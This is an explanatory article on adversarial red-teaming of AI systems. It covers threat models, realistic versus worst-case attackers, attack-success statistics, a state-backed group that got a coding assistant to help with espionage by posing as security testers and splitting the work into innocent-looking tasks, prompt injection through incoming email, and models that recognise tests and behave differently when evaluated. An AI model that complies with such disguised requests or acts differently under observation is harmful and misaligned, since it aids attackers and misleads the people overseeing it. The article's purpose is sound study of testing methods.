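# Realism and developer cooperation in adversarial red-teaming of AI systems

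## What red-teaming is and what its results can show

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. The people or programs that attack are the red team, and those who build or defend the system are the blue team. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer in ordinary language) or a product that runs on one. Developers, governments and outside researchers all use red-teaming, but they often mean different things by the term.

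*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy would. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. All these exercises had an imagined opponent with its own aims.

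AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from computer security, and it lost some of its meaning. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, the White House co-hosted a contest in which thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a (fake) credit card number. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the contest in effect equated red-teaming with prompting, meaning typing requests that get round a model's restrictions. An input that gets round them is called a jailbreak. The restrictions are part of the model's safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop misuse, including trained refusals, filters and account bans. Prompting of this kind is closer to stress-testing software than to a break-in, and it leaves out attacks made outside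 the chat window, such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data. Google and NVIDIA had by then published accounts of their own red-teaming, which covered more than prompting.

Official definitions of red-teaming differ. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentions red-teaming eight times, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues noted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The order defines it as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it more loosely as the use of people or AI to explore a new system's potential risks in a structured way, which does not require an adversary. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main objective of existing practice as coverage, meaning a view of every harm a model might do. A team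 seeking coverage spreads its time over many harms, while a team imitating an attacker may spend all of its time on one.

In December 2024, CSET (2025) brought together people from universities, government and industry to discuss AI testing. They generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, although some practitioners dispute this. They also acknowledged that the field had no best practices. The line between red-teaming and capability elicitation was particularly unclear. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, whether or not anyone has tried to prevent it, while red-teaming in the stricter sense means getting past someone's defences.

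### How it differs from other tests

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads and summarises each employee's email, and can write and send replies. Several kinds of test apply to such an assistant.

| Kind of test | What the testers do with the email assistant | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Run a fixed set of messages through it and score the answers | How it compares with other assistants on those messages |
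| Penetration test | Probe the surrounding software (logins, mail server, permissions) for technical holes | Which holes exist and whether an intruder could use them |
| Bug bounty | Report flaws from outside, in answer to a standing offer of payment | Whatever the outsiders chose to look for |
| Audit | Check settings, records and procedures against a written standard | Whether it complies |
| Red-teaming | Play a particular adversary, say a competitor who wants next year's prices, and pursue that goal by the routes open to such a competitor | Whether that adversary could succeed |

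DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale has tested roughly 30 models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were generally about 50% accurate, the best reached about 67%, and they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as possibly dangerous. The scores are comparable because every model faces the same questions. Unlike a red team, however, a benchmark of this sort does not change its approach when a model refuses.

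Penetration testing is harder to separate from red-teaming. In the computer-security literature that Feffer and colleagues cite, a penetration tester looks for vulnerabilities, whereas a red team first models an adversary and then maps the vulnerabilities as that adversary would see them. A red team that attacks the email assistant will probably do some penetration testing too. The same literature warns against treating red-teaming as an audit, because people may then share less about possible weaknesses, presumably to avoid a bad grade.

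Testers must also decide whether to attack the model alone or the whole deployed system. A tester using a plain chat window is attacking only the model. The deployed assistant also includes the mailbox it can read, the company's instructions, the rules on where it may send mail, and any employees who review its drafts. Results for one are a poor guide to the other. The model might refuse every direct request to forward confidential mail, but the assistant might still act on text in an incoming message that it mistakes for its owner's instructions. Or a simple block on outside addresses might stop the leak even if the model complies at once.

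CSET reports that most exercises test the individual model in isolation, which makes sense when testers have little time. But how much a language model helps a cyberattacker depends partly on the network under attack, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming of both the model and the wider system, with the system-level work running through seven stages from a product's inception to its retirement. At inception, their red team would ask whether a company needs AI to handle its email. This brings back part of the military tradition of challenging one's own side's plans, but it is very different from an attack, and it would be difficult to say whether such a review had succeeded.

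### Who does the testing

The developer is the company that builds the AI system and controls access to it. Large developers have their own red teams and also invite external testers, meaning red-teamers or evaluators whom the developer does not employ. OpenAI engaged outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, and later put out an open call for specialists to join its *Red Teaming Network*. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists among its purposes discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards and increasing public trust in the company's risk assessments. A test can increase trust without uncovering new risks or stress-testing safeguards. OpenAI says that designing a red-teaming campaign includes defining the scope, selecting the testers, deciding which version of the model they get and choosing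 the format of their reports.

Government institutes form a second group. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before their release. It has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews; access resumed after 17 days. Earlier that month Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to that model (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

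The British institute's American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows an executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department and has tested both frontier models and their safeguards. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

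Independent evaluators include firms such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI, both part of the group of organisations that formed around AISI. Developers and researchers also hire contractors, including crowdworkers paid by the hour for short tasks. Volunteers take part in public events like the one at DEF CON.

### What early practice looked like

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared six publicly reported exercises with 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the DEF CON contest. The survey is best read as a historical account, because those models are long out of date and the companies disclosed only part of what they did.

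Red-teaming exercises ranged in purpose from testing for specific national security risks to searching generally for "harmful" behaviour. Developers often chose the general approach because they hoped for varied results, but they did not always get them. In one exercise, testers with little time kept returning to the same area because harmful output was easy to produce there. Most teams tested the model through an ordinary programming interface, while some experts received versions without safety guardrails.

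The exercises differed most in their setting. Crowdworkers and event participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas red-teaming in two of the exercises reportedly went on for six or seven months before release. Assumptions about the attacker varied as widely, from a person who can only type prompts to someone who can poison the training data or run a private copy of the model. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, 19 dealt only with harms that the survey treats as unacceptable in any context, such as the leaking of private information, and 14 covered both. An email assistant that gives away the contents of a mailbox is an example of the second, less studied kind of harm.

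Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. This may partly be a selection effect, because a search of public reports will rarely find a model that a company quietly dropped. Half of the exercises published examples of what they found, and one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Reporting followed no common standards, and readers often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

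This is the basis for the warning about "security theater", a term for measures that reassure people without protecting them. A developer could reassure regulators by announcing that it had red-teamed a model, without saying against whom, for how long or with what consequences. Feffer and colleagues still saw some value in the exercises, since in all six cases red-teaming exposed behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also acknowledged that companies might do more in private. They objected to offering red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern.

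### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If the red team playing the competitor gets the price list out of the email assistant, the company learns that a route exists and can inspect it and try to close it. If the team works for two weeks and gets nothing, the assistant may be secure. But the team may also have lacked skill or time, or agreed beforehand not to try the route a real competitor would take.

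Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that in computer security, observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. One successful attack within the adversary's reach is enough to prove insecurity, while a failed test rules out only the attacks the team tried. Herley also argued that experience cannot refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, because a system that has gone without it unharmed might still be breached later. Testing can therefore show that a safeguard is insufficient, but not that it is unnecessary.

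A failed attack may show only the limits of the attacker, not that the system is secure. AISI built a simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. In two evaluations, it tested whether AI models could break in on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Anyone who had judged the network only by the first model's results would have thought it secure.

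Successful attacks also need careful interpretation, because they prove a weakness only in the system tested, under the conditions of the test. The product people use may not have the same weakness. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so its runs are evidence of what the models can do, but not of whether a member of the public could get them to do it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre added that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

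Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. This is easy with the email assistant, because the price list either reaches an outside mailbox or it doesn't. It is much harder to judge whether an answer is harmful, and researchers often leave that judgment to another AI model, which makes mistakes. Judging success correctly matters more now that red-teaming, once mainly a way to learn what kinds of weakness a system has, increasingly produces numbers, usually the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attempts judged successful.

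*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical analogy to explain when attack success rates can be compared. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If the first figure counts survival after two years and the second after three, the difference doesn't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Attack success rates have the same problem when two studies set different goals for the attacker, give it different resources or judge success differently. For a sound comparison, the paper requires that the underlying quantities make sense to compare and that each rate validly measures its quantity. A low rate for the email assistant is therefore a reason to prefer it to a rival only if both faced comparable attackers. That requires a threat model, which is a written statement of who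 the attackers are, what they want and what means they have.

A failed attack still has some value as evidence, depending on how likely the team was to succeed if a weakness existed. That likelihood depends partly on effort. A skilled team with plenty of time and few restrictions would probably have found a serious flaw in the email assistant, so its failure is some reason for confidence. A team that had only an afternoon and could not email the assistant from outside would have missed most flaws, so its failure provides little reason for confidence, even though both teams might report "no serious findings". According to CSET, red-teaming gives a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, but people too often take it as an assurance that a model is safe.

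The developer usually sets those conditions and also stands to gain from a clean result. Readers cannot tell whether such a result reflects a strong system or a weak test unless they know what the testers could see and try, and how closely the testers resembled the people they were imitating. Feffer and colleagues raise the last point in their list of questions for anyone planning an exercise, asking whether the testers' resources realistically mirror those of the adversary.

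## What makes a simulated attacker realistic

Attacker realism is how closely the attacker in a test matches the attackers a system will face. A test can be realistic in some respects and not in others. For example, testers may have the same goal as a real attacker but ten times the budget, or they may have the right budget but no reason to fear getting caught. It therefore helps to compare the simulated attacker with the real one on each attribute separately. A red team records these attributes in its threat model.

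CSET illustrates the choice with a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars would give its red team lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about someone persuading an employee to open the vault, personnel files would be more useful. The two tests can also interfere with each other, because a tester carrying lockpicks will have trouble winning the staff's trust.

### The fields of a threat model

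The table defines six fields and fills them in for the competitor who wants next year's prices from the email assistant. The details are invented, but a useful threat model has about this much detail.

| Field | What it records | The competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the attacker wants, and what counts as success | The price list, in a mailbox outside the company, before bids close in six weeks |
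| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the system and its defences | That an assistant reads and answers the company's mail, and the names of a few sales staff; nothing about its instructions or filters |
| Access | Where the attacker can touch the system | Can email any employee from outside; has no account and sees only the replies it receives |
| Skill | What the attacker is able to do | One competent IT contractor who writes convincing business mail but has no background in AI research |
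| Money and time | What the attacker can spend | £5,000 and six weeks of part-time work |
| Risk of detection | What would give the attacker away, and what discovery would cost | The mail filter or an alert employee could notice; discovery would mean a lawsuit and exclusion from the bidding, so the competitor stops at the first sign of suspicion |

Published frameworks cover these fields unevenly. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme Microsoft's AI red team uses to record the system, the actor, the attack techniques, the weakness and the impact. Its worked example is also an email assistant, which a scammer tricks into showing its user a malicious link. In CSET's example, which is closer to the competitor, outsiders who know something about the assistant try to make it send them company data. Neither scheme has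 a separate field for money, time or the risk of getting caught. Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI come closer to covering these in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025). They ask how many malicious users there are, what they want and why, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can query it repeatedly.

A single wrong field can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the testers work from an employee's desk and ask the assistant 200 times, in different words, to forward the price list to an outside address. It refuses every time, and the company decides its prices are safe. But the competitor can only send mail from outside, and nobody tested what the assistant does with instructions that arrive in a message. Because the access field was wrong, the company has learned only about dishonest employees, who could probably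 open the price list themselves.

An error about detection can mislead the company in the opposite direction. Suppose each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of extracting the prices, independently of the others. Testers with nothing to fear send 5,000 messages, which gives them a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and they report that the competitor would almost certainly succeed. But the competitor, afraid of a lawsuit, sends only ten messages and has about a 1% chance. A criminal gang could send one message to each of 1,000 similar companies and have a 63% chance of getting something from at least one of them, although no company would receive more than one odd email.

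Errors in the remaining fields are often less obvious. Testers who have read the assistant's instructions may succeed with a message that the competitor could never have written. Their success is still informative, because a former employee might know those instructions, but it doesn't show that the competitor could succeed. If the testers try to make the assistant write something offensive, the company learns little about the risk to its prices, whether or not they succeed.

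### Realistic, typical and worst-case attackers

A worst-case attacker is as strong as possible in every respect. It knows all the defences, has a copy of the model, expert skill and unlimited time, and does not care about being discovered. A typical attacker is the most common kind. A realistic attacker has a combination of aims, means and fears that could plausibly occur, however rarely. For the email assistant, the typical attacker is probably a scammer who emails thousands of companies and has never heard of this one. The competitor is much rarer but still realistic, and could do more damage.

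Worst-case assumptions do not always describe a possible attacker. Some researchers give the simulated attacker full access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but allow it only to search for clever inputs. Wang and colleagues object that anyone with the weights could also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), and that a few rounds of this are generally enough to break its safeguards. Full access makes the simulated attacker very powerful, but it is hard to think of a real attacker who would have the weights and not fine-tune the model.

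Their older example comes from image recognition, where researchers commonly assume that an attacker may add any disturbance δ to a picture as long as its size stays within a fixed limit, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, so that a person would not notice the change. The limit makes the problem mathematically precise, but real attackers do not have to respect it, and most members of the public cannot see inside the model they are attacking. Wang and colleagues add that researchers had not solved even this simple version after more than a decade of work, which makes them doubtful about the far messier threat models needed for language models.

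### Does the worst case cover everyone else?

There is an appealing argument for ignoring all this and testing only the worst case:

1. The worst-case attacker has every means that a weaker attacker has, and more.
2. So any attack open to a weaker attacker is also open to the worst-case attacker.
3. A red team with the worst-case attacker's means would find any attack open to that attacker.
4. The red team found none.
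5. So no weaker attacker can succeed.

The first two steps are nearly true by definition, but the third is much less secure because it moves from what a team could do to what it would do. Even a very well-equipped red team has limited time and will tend to spend it on attacks that use its equipment. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in Microsoft's operations, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods use the model's internal mathematics to calculate an effective input, so they need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model. A team with such access may spend weeks on calculations when a plainly worded email would have worked.

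In a study of real attackers cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Apruzzese and others examined 100 web pages, probably built to steal passwords, that had evaded a machine-learning detector. The people behind the pages used simple tricks such as cropping images or stretching a logo. They knew how such pages work and apparently did not need the advanced attacks covered in most of the research literature.

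The third step also depends on the red team having thought of every kind of attack. One Microsoft operation targeted an application that used generative AI to process video. An attacker could have reached internal resources through an outdated piece of ordinary video software. A test that gave the team complete access to the AI model and unlimited prompts would have missed this weakness, because the attack did not go through the model. People who design a worst case usually strengthen the attacker in ways they already have in mind, so the test can leave out an easy attack of a different kind.

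Bans and detection raise a different problem when the red team succeeds. An attacker without limits can be expected to succeed against a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will bring it out. Every system would then fail a true worst-case test, and the company could not tell a well-defended assistant from a poorly defended one. It might even drop a mail filter that would have stopped the competitor on the second day, because the worst-case attacker defeated it.

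The aim in practical security, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. One can write a simple version of this as an inequality. If *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of the prize, *C* the cost of trying, *q* the chance of getting caught and *L* the loss that follows, the attack pays only when

*pV* > *C* + *qL*.

If the price list is worth £50,000 to the competitor and ten messages give it a 1% chance of getting the list, the expected gain is £500, well below its £5,000 budget even before it considers the lawsuit. A worst-case test in effect sets *C* and *L* to zero. Not every attacker calculates like this. A foreign intelligence service may value the prize very highly and care little about being discovered, but then the threat model should include that service.

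The worst-case argument is still partly right, because a failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the team was more capable than any likely attacker. Wang and colleagues concede that testing with full access to the weights may help a developer reach a higher standard of robustness, even for a model that the public will only use through an interface. Worst-case testing is also easier to defend where one harmful answer could be catastrophic, because a ban would come too late. But it cannot replace testing against the attackers a model might actually face.

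### Attacking the whole system

Wang and colleagues want researchers to put realistic threat models first and then test the system as a whole. They distinguish the model, the product people use, and the system, which includes the product's users, its monitoring and the engineers who maintain it. They argue that a developer has ways of limiting harm that do not appear in a test of the model alone. The developer can monitor whole conversations as well as individual requests for signs of misuse, ban users who keep asking for harmful things, and fix a weakness soon after someone finds it.

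These measures change what counts as a realistic attack. An attacker who needs thousands of obviously harmful requests is unrealistic if the deployed service bans suspicious users, and Wang and colleagues say that tests of such services should assume limited queries. They also want red teams to attack the monitoring by trying to finish a harmful task unnoticed. For the email assistant, testers would leave the mail filter on, let the security staff respond, and record whether the prices got out before anyone blocked the sender. Testers of chatbots should prefer long conversations to single messages, since models trained to resist a single harmful message often comply over several turns.

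The proposal is a position paper and does not measure how many attackers a ban would stop. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to harms that build up over many requests. Bans would work best if a small share of users made most of the harmful requests, and poorly if banned attackers could quickly return under another name. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem of returning attackers and call for better ways to detect duplicate accounts and confirm users' identities.

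They also ask red teams to report the "delta", their word for the remaining difference between a test and reality. Part of the delta comes from differences in skill, resources and motivation between testers and criminals, and part from the test environment, which is usually simpler than the real one. They warn against relying on scores for a similar reason. A team that tries only one jailbreak, and succeeds, will report a failure rate of 100%. If it adds 99 attempts that don't work, the rate drops to 1%, although the model has the same weakness.

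Microsoft's experience broadly supports testing whole systems. By October 2024, its red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the real-world harm that could result and working backwards to how an adversary might cause it. Testers also save effort by knowing what the system can do. Encoded attacks are not worth trying on a small model that cannot decode them, but a larger model may be vulnerable because it can. The same model also needs different tests when one customer uses it for creative writing and another for summarising patient records.

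Microsoft's red team also imitates users who are not attackers. In one operation it played users in distress, including someone who had lost a relative and someone who said they intended to harm themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a system to produce harmful content for an innocent user than for someone who worked hard to get it. A team that typed only hostile prompts would miss this problem. Attacker realism doesn't strictly apply to such a test, which has no attacker, but the fields for knowledge, access and goal still do.

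Bullwinkel and colleagues offer lessons and five case studies, but they do not count how often simple attacks beat elaborate ones or compare different testing approaches on the same products. Their account is good evidence that simple attacks and failures outside the model occur, but it cannot show how common they are across the industry.

### Instructions as part of the threat model

Unlike a competitor, a hired red-teamer has to be told what to aim for, and the wording of the instructions may affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* by reviewing earlier instructions and then running controlled simulations. The review covered 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and from a request to make the AI behave badly to a named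 risk with its own list of subcategories. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers identified thirteen dimensions on which exercises varied.

The simulations used five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI had written for human red-teamers. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) and at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the general category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added one specific weapon. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, refined them automatically, and used them against five target models with publicly available weights. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored each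 reply out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of the harm | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of adding detail depended on the kind of harm, which the averages don't show. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%) and for harm to autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%). For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for the two more specific versions. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe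 harm triggered the model's refusals. An organiser who names the most severe risk to be thorough might therefore get a misleadingly low success rate.

The researchers compared these influences using a statistical model of the odds of success. A typical change in the kind of harm specified in the instructions shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31. These shifts would raise a success rate of 17% to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively. The choice of harm mattered almost as much as the choice of model, but neither effect is very large. Together, the four properties in the table explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes, which is modest support for the paper's claim that instructions strongly shape results.

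The findings about detail are the most reliable, because the researchers varied it deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the five original templates, so other features of those templates could explain the differences. The result for definitions was also close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.042). Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the work with a more advanced proprietary model, first as attacker and then as target. However, no humans took part in the attacks, and a person can ignore instructions they find unhelpful or ask a question.

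The goal field matters most for attacker realism because the organiser's wording replaces the attacker's own intentions. A low success rate may partly reflect that wording. Feffer and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose the instructions or, where that would be dangerous, to describe them along the thirteen dimensions. Readers could then at least check whether the simulated attacker was looking for the same thing as a real one.

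### What documented attackers did

Developers can compare their simulated attackers with people who have misused their products. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

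GTG-1002 differed from the attacker in a simple jailbreak test in almost every field. It sought intelligence from particular organisations, whereas such a test checks only whether the model produces a forbidden answer. To get the model to cooperate, the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences and split the campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate. A red team that sent openly malicious requests and counted refusals would have learned little about this group. The group used mostly standard, freely available security software, so its skill lay in connecting the tools.

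Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. A threat model that counts only hours of human labour would badly underestimate such a group. However, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

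Anthropic eventually detected and stopped the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them over a ten-day investigation. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that the test should include monitoring. But the group had already broken into several organisations by then, so a realistic test of this defence would need to measure how much an attacker achieves before being banned.

GTG-1002 was a realistic attacker but far from a typical one. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of these users (560) had sought help developing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used the AI to move from one compromised machine to others inside a network, and they had higher risk scores on average. The median user employed 16 techniques, while GTG-1002 employed 30.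 Dozens of medium-risk users employed about as many, but GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 because of how it combined its techniques.

In the same data, technical sophistication was a poor guide to danger, correlating only weakly with the rest of the risk score (*r* = 0.28). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity by suspected state groups, criminals and individuals between December 2025 and August 2026, goes further and states that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. If this is right, a threat model that gives an amateur only amateur abilities is out of date, because amateurs can now use AI models.

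The 2026 report also describes attacks that weaken the case for relying on bans. Criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning that key would hurt its rightful owner and deprive the thief of only one stolen key. A suspected Russian espionage group had set up AI agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware when it was detected. For attackers like these, both *q* and *L* in the inequality above may be small.

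All of this evidence comes from one company, which can see only how people use its own models. The 832 accounts are those on which Anthropic had enough detail, and Anthropic devised the risk score itself. It also warns that the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. More seriously, the data include only people whom Anthropic caught. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Threat reports are a good source of attackers to include in a test, but an attacker's absence from them is a poor reason to leave it out.

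### When the model recognises the test

A test may reproduce the attacker faithfully and still seem artificial to the AI model. Wang and colleagues note that a model may recognise an exercise, particularly when researchers threaten it in exaggerated ways, and may then "play along". This ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, can bias a result in either direction, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual or may comply because it assumes nothing is at stake. GTG-1002 exploited the second possibility by presenting a real attack as a security test.

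Whether the model recognises a test matters most in tests for misalignment, which look for harmful behaviour that the model initiates. The possible adversary in these tests is the model itself, so researchers need a convincing situation in which it could, for example, sabotage its developer's work. If the model realises the situation is staged, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real one.

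AISI examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for this kind of sabotage over three working days and saw none, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. When AISI asked directly, Opus 4.6 appeared better at recognising tests than two earlier Claude models. Shown two conversations, one of them a test, it picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. It recognised a single test conversation 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% and 12.5%. Yet it mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the earlier models. How often a model mentions a test is therefore an unreliable measure of how often it has noticed one.

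Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026 but decided against a formal assessment at that stage. It explained why in a statement co-written with Anthropic for the system card. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. Apollo and Anthropic added that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

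This was a judgment about the test and the time it would take, and Apollo reported no disagreement with Anthropic over access. Time was short. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a web page that lists its assessments, dates the Opus 4.6 entry 5 February, twelve days after the first version arrived. Apollo's observation is harder to reconcile with AISI's figure of 2.3%. The two organisations used different scenarios and may have had different versions of the model, so how much suspicion a model expresses probably depends partly on how convincing the test is.

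Anthropic tried to estimate how much this awareness mattered by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. It concluded that awareness may have modestly reduced Opus 4.6's concerning behaviour. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the developer and depends on how well the technique worked. Awareness does not always prevent an outside assessment. In May 2026 Apollo published findings on Meta's Muse Spark, even though it had observed a higher rate of evaluation awareness in that model than in any other it had tested.

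## How much effort a test must represent

A red team can match an attacker's goal, knowledge and access exactly and still stop too soon. The effort that goes into an attack consists of the number of attempts, the hours people spend, their skill, and their freedom to adapt each attempt based on how the last one turned out.

These parts of effort are hard to convert into one another. A script can send 3,000 messages in an hour, while a contractor might spend a week on one. A hundred beginners working an hour each put in as many hours as one expert working for two and a half weeks, but they probably won't find the same weaknesses. Even an attempt is hard to define. If a tester needs forty messages to talk a chatbot into something, that could count as one success in one attempt or one success in forty.

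### From one attempt to a campaign

A company needs to know whether an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, and the success rate of a single attempt does not answer that directly. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts do not affect one another, then *k* attempts will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

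1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Suppose a red team makes *n* attempts and every one fails. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate, *p*, may be higher. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which *n* failures in a row would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

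If testers sent the email assistant 3,000 messages and never got the price list, the rule would put the upper limit on *p* at 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If *p* were that high, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages would have a 63% chance of getting the list at least once. But 0.1% is a limit, not an estimate, so the test result is consistent both with an assistant that would probably reveal the list to such an attacker and with one that never would.

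Testers who rely on failed attempts as evidence need to make many more attempts than the attacker will. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. To show with the same confidence that a campaign of 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the red team would need about 58,000 attempts without a success. A small team working by hand cannot do that, so it needs some other reason to trust the system. For example, if the assistant has no permission to send mail outside the company, the team doesn't need repeated attempts to show that an attacker can't make it do so.

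### What the rate counts

The formula needs a success rate per attempt, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the attack success rate in jailbreaking studies is usually the share of goals, such as getting help with a fake login page, that the attacker achieved. Studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal, and a researcher can raise the rate by allowing more.

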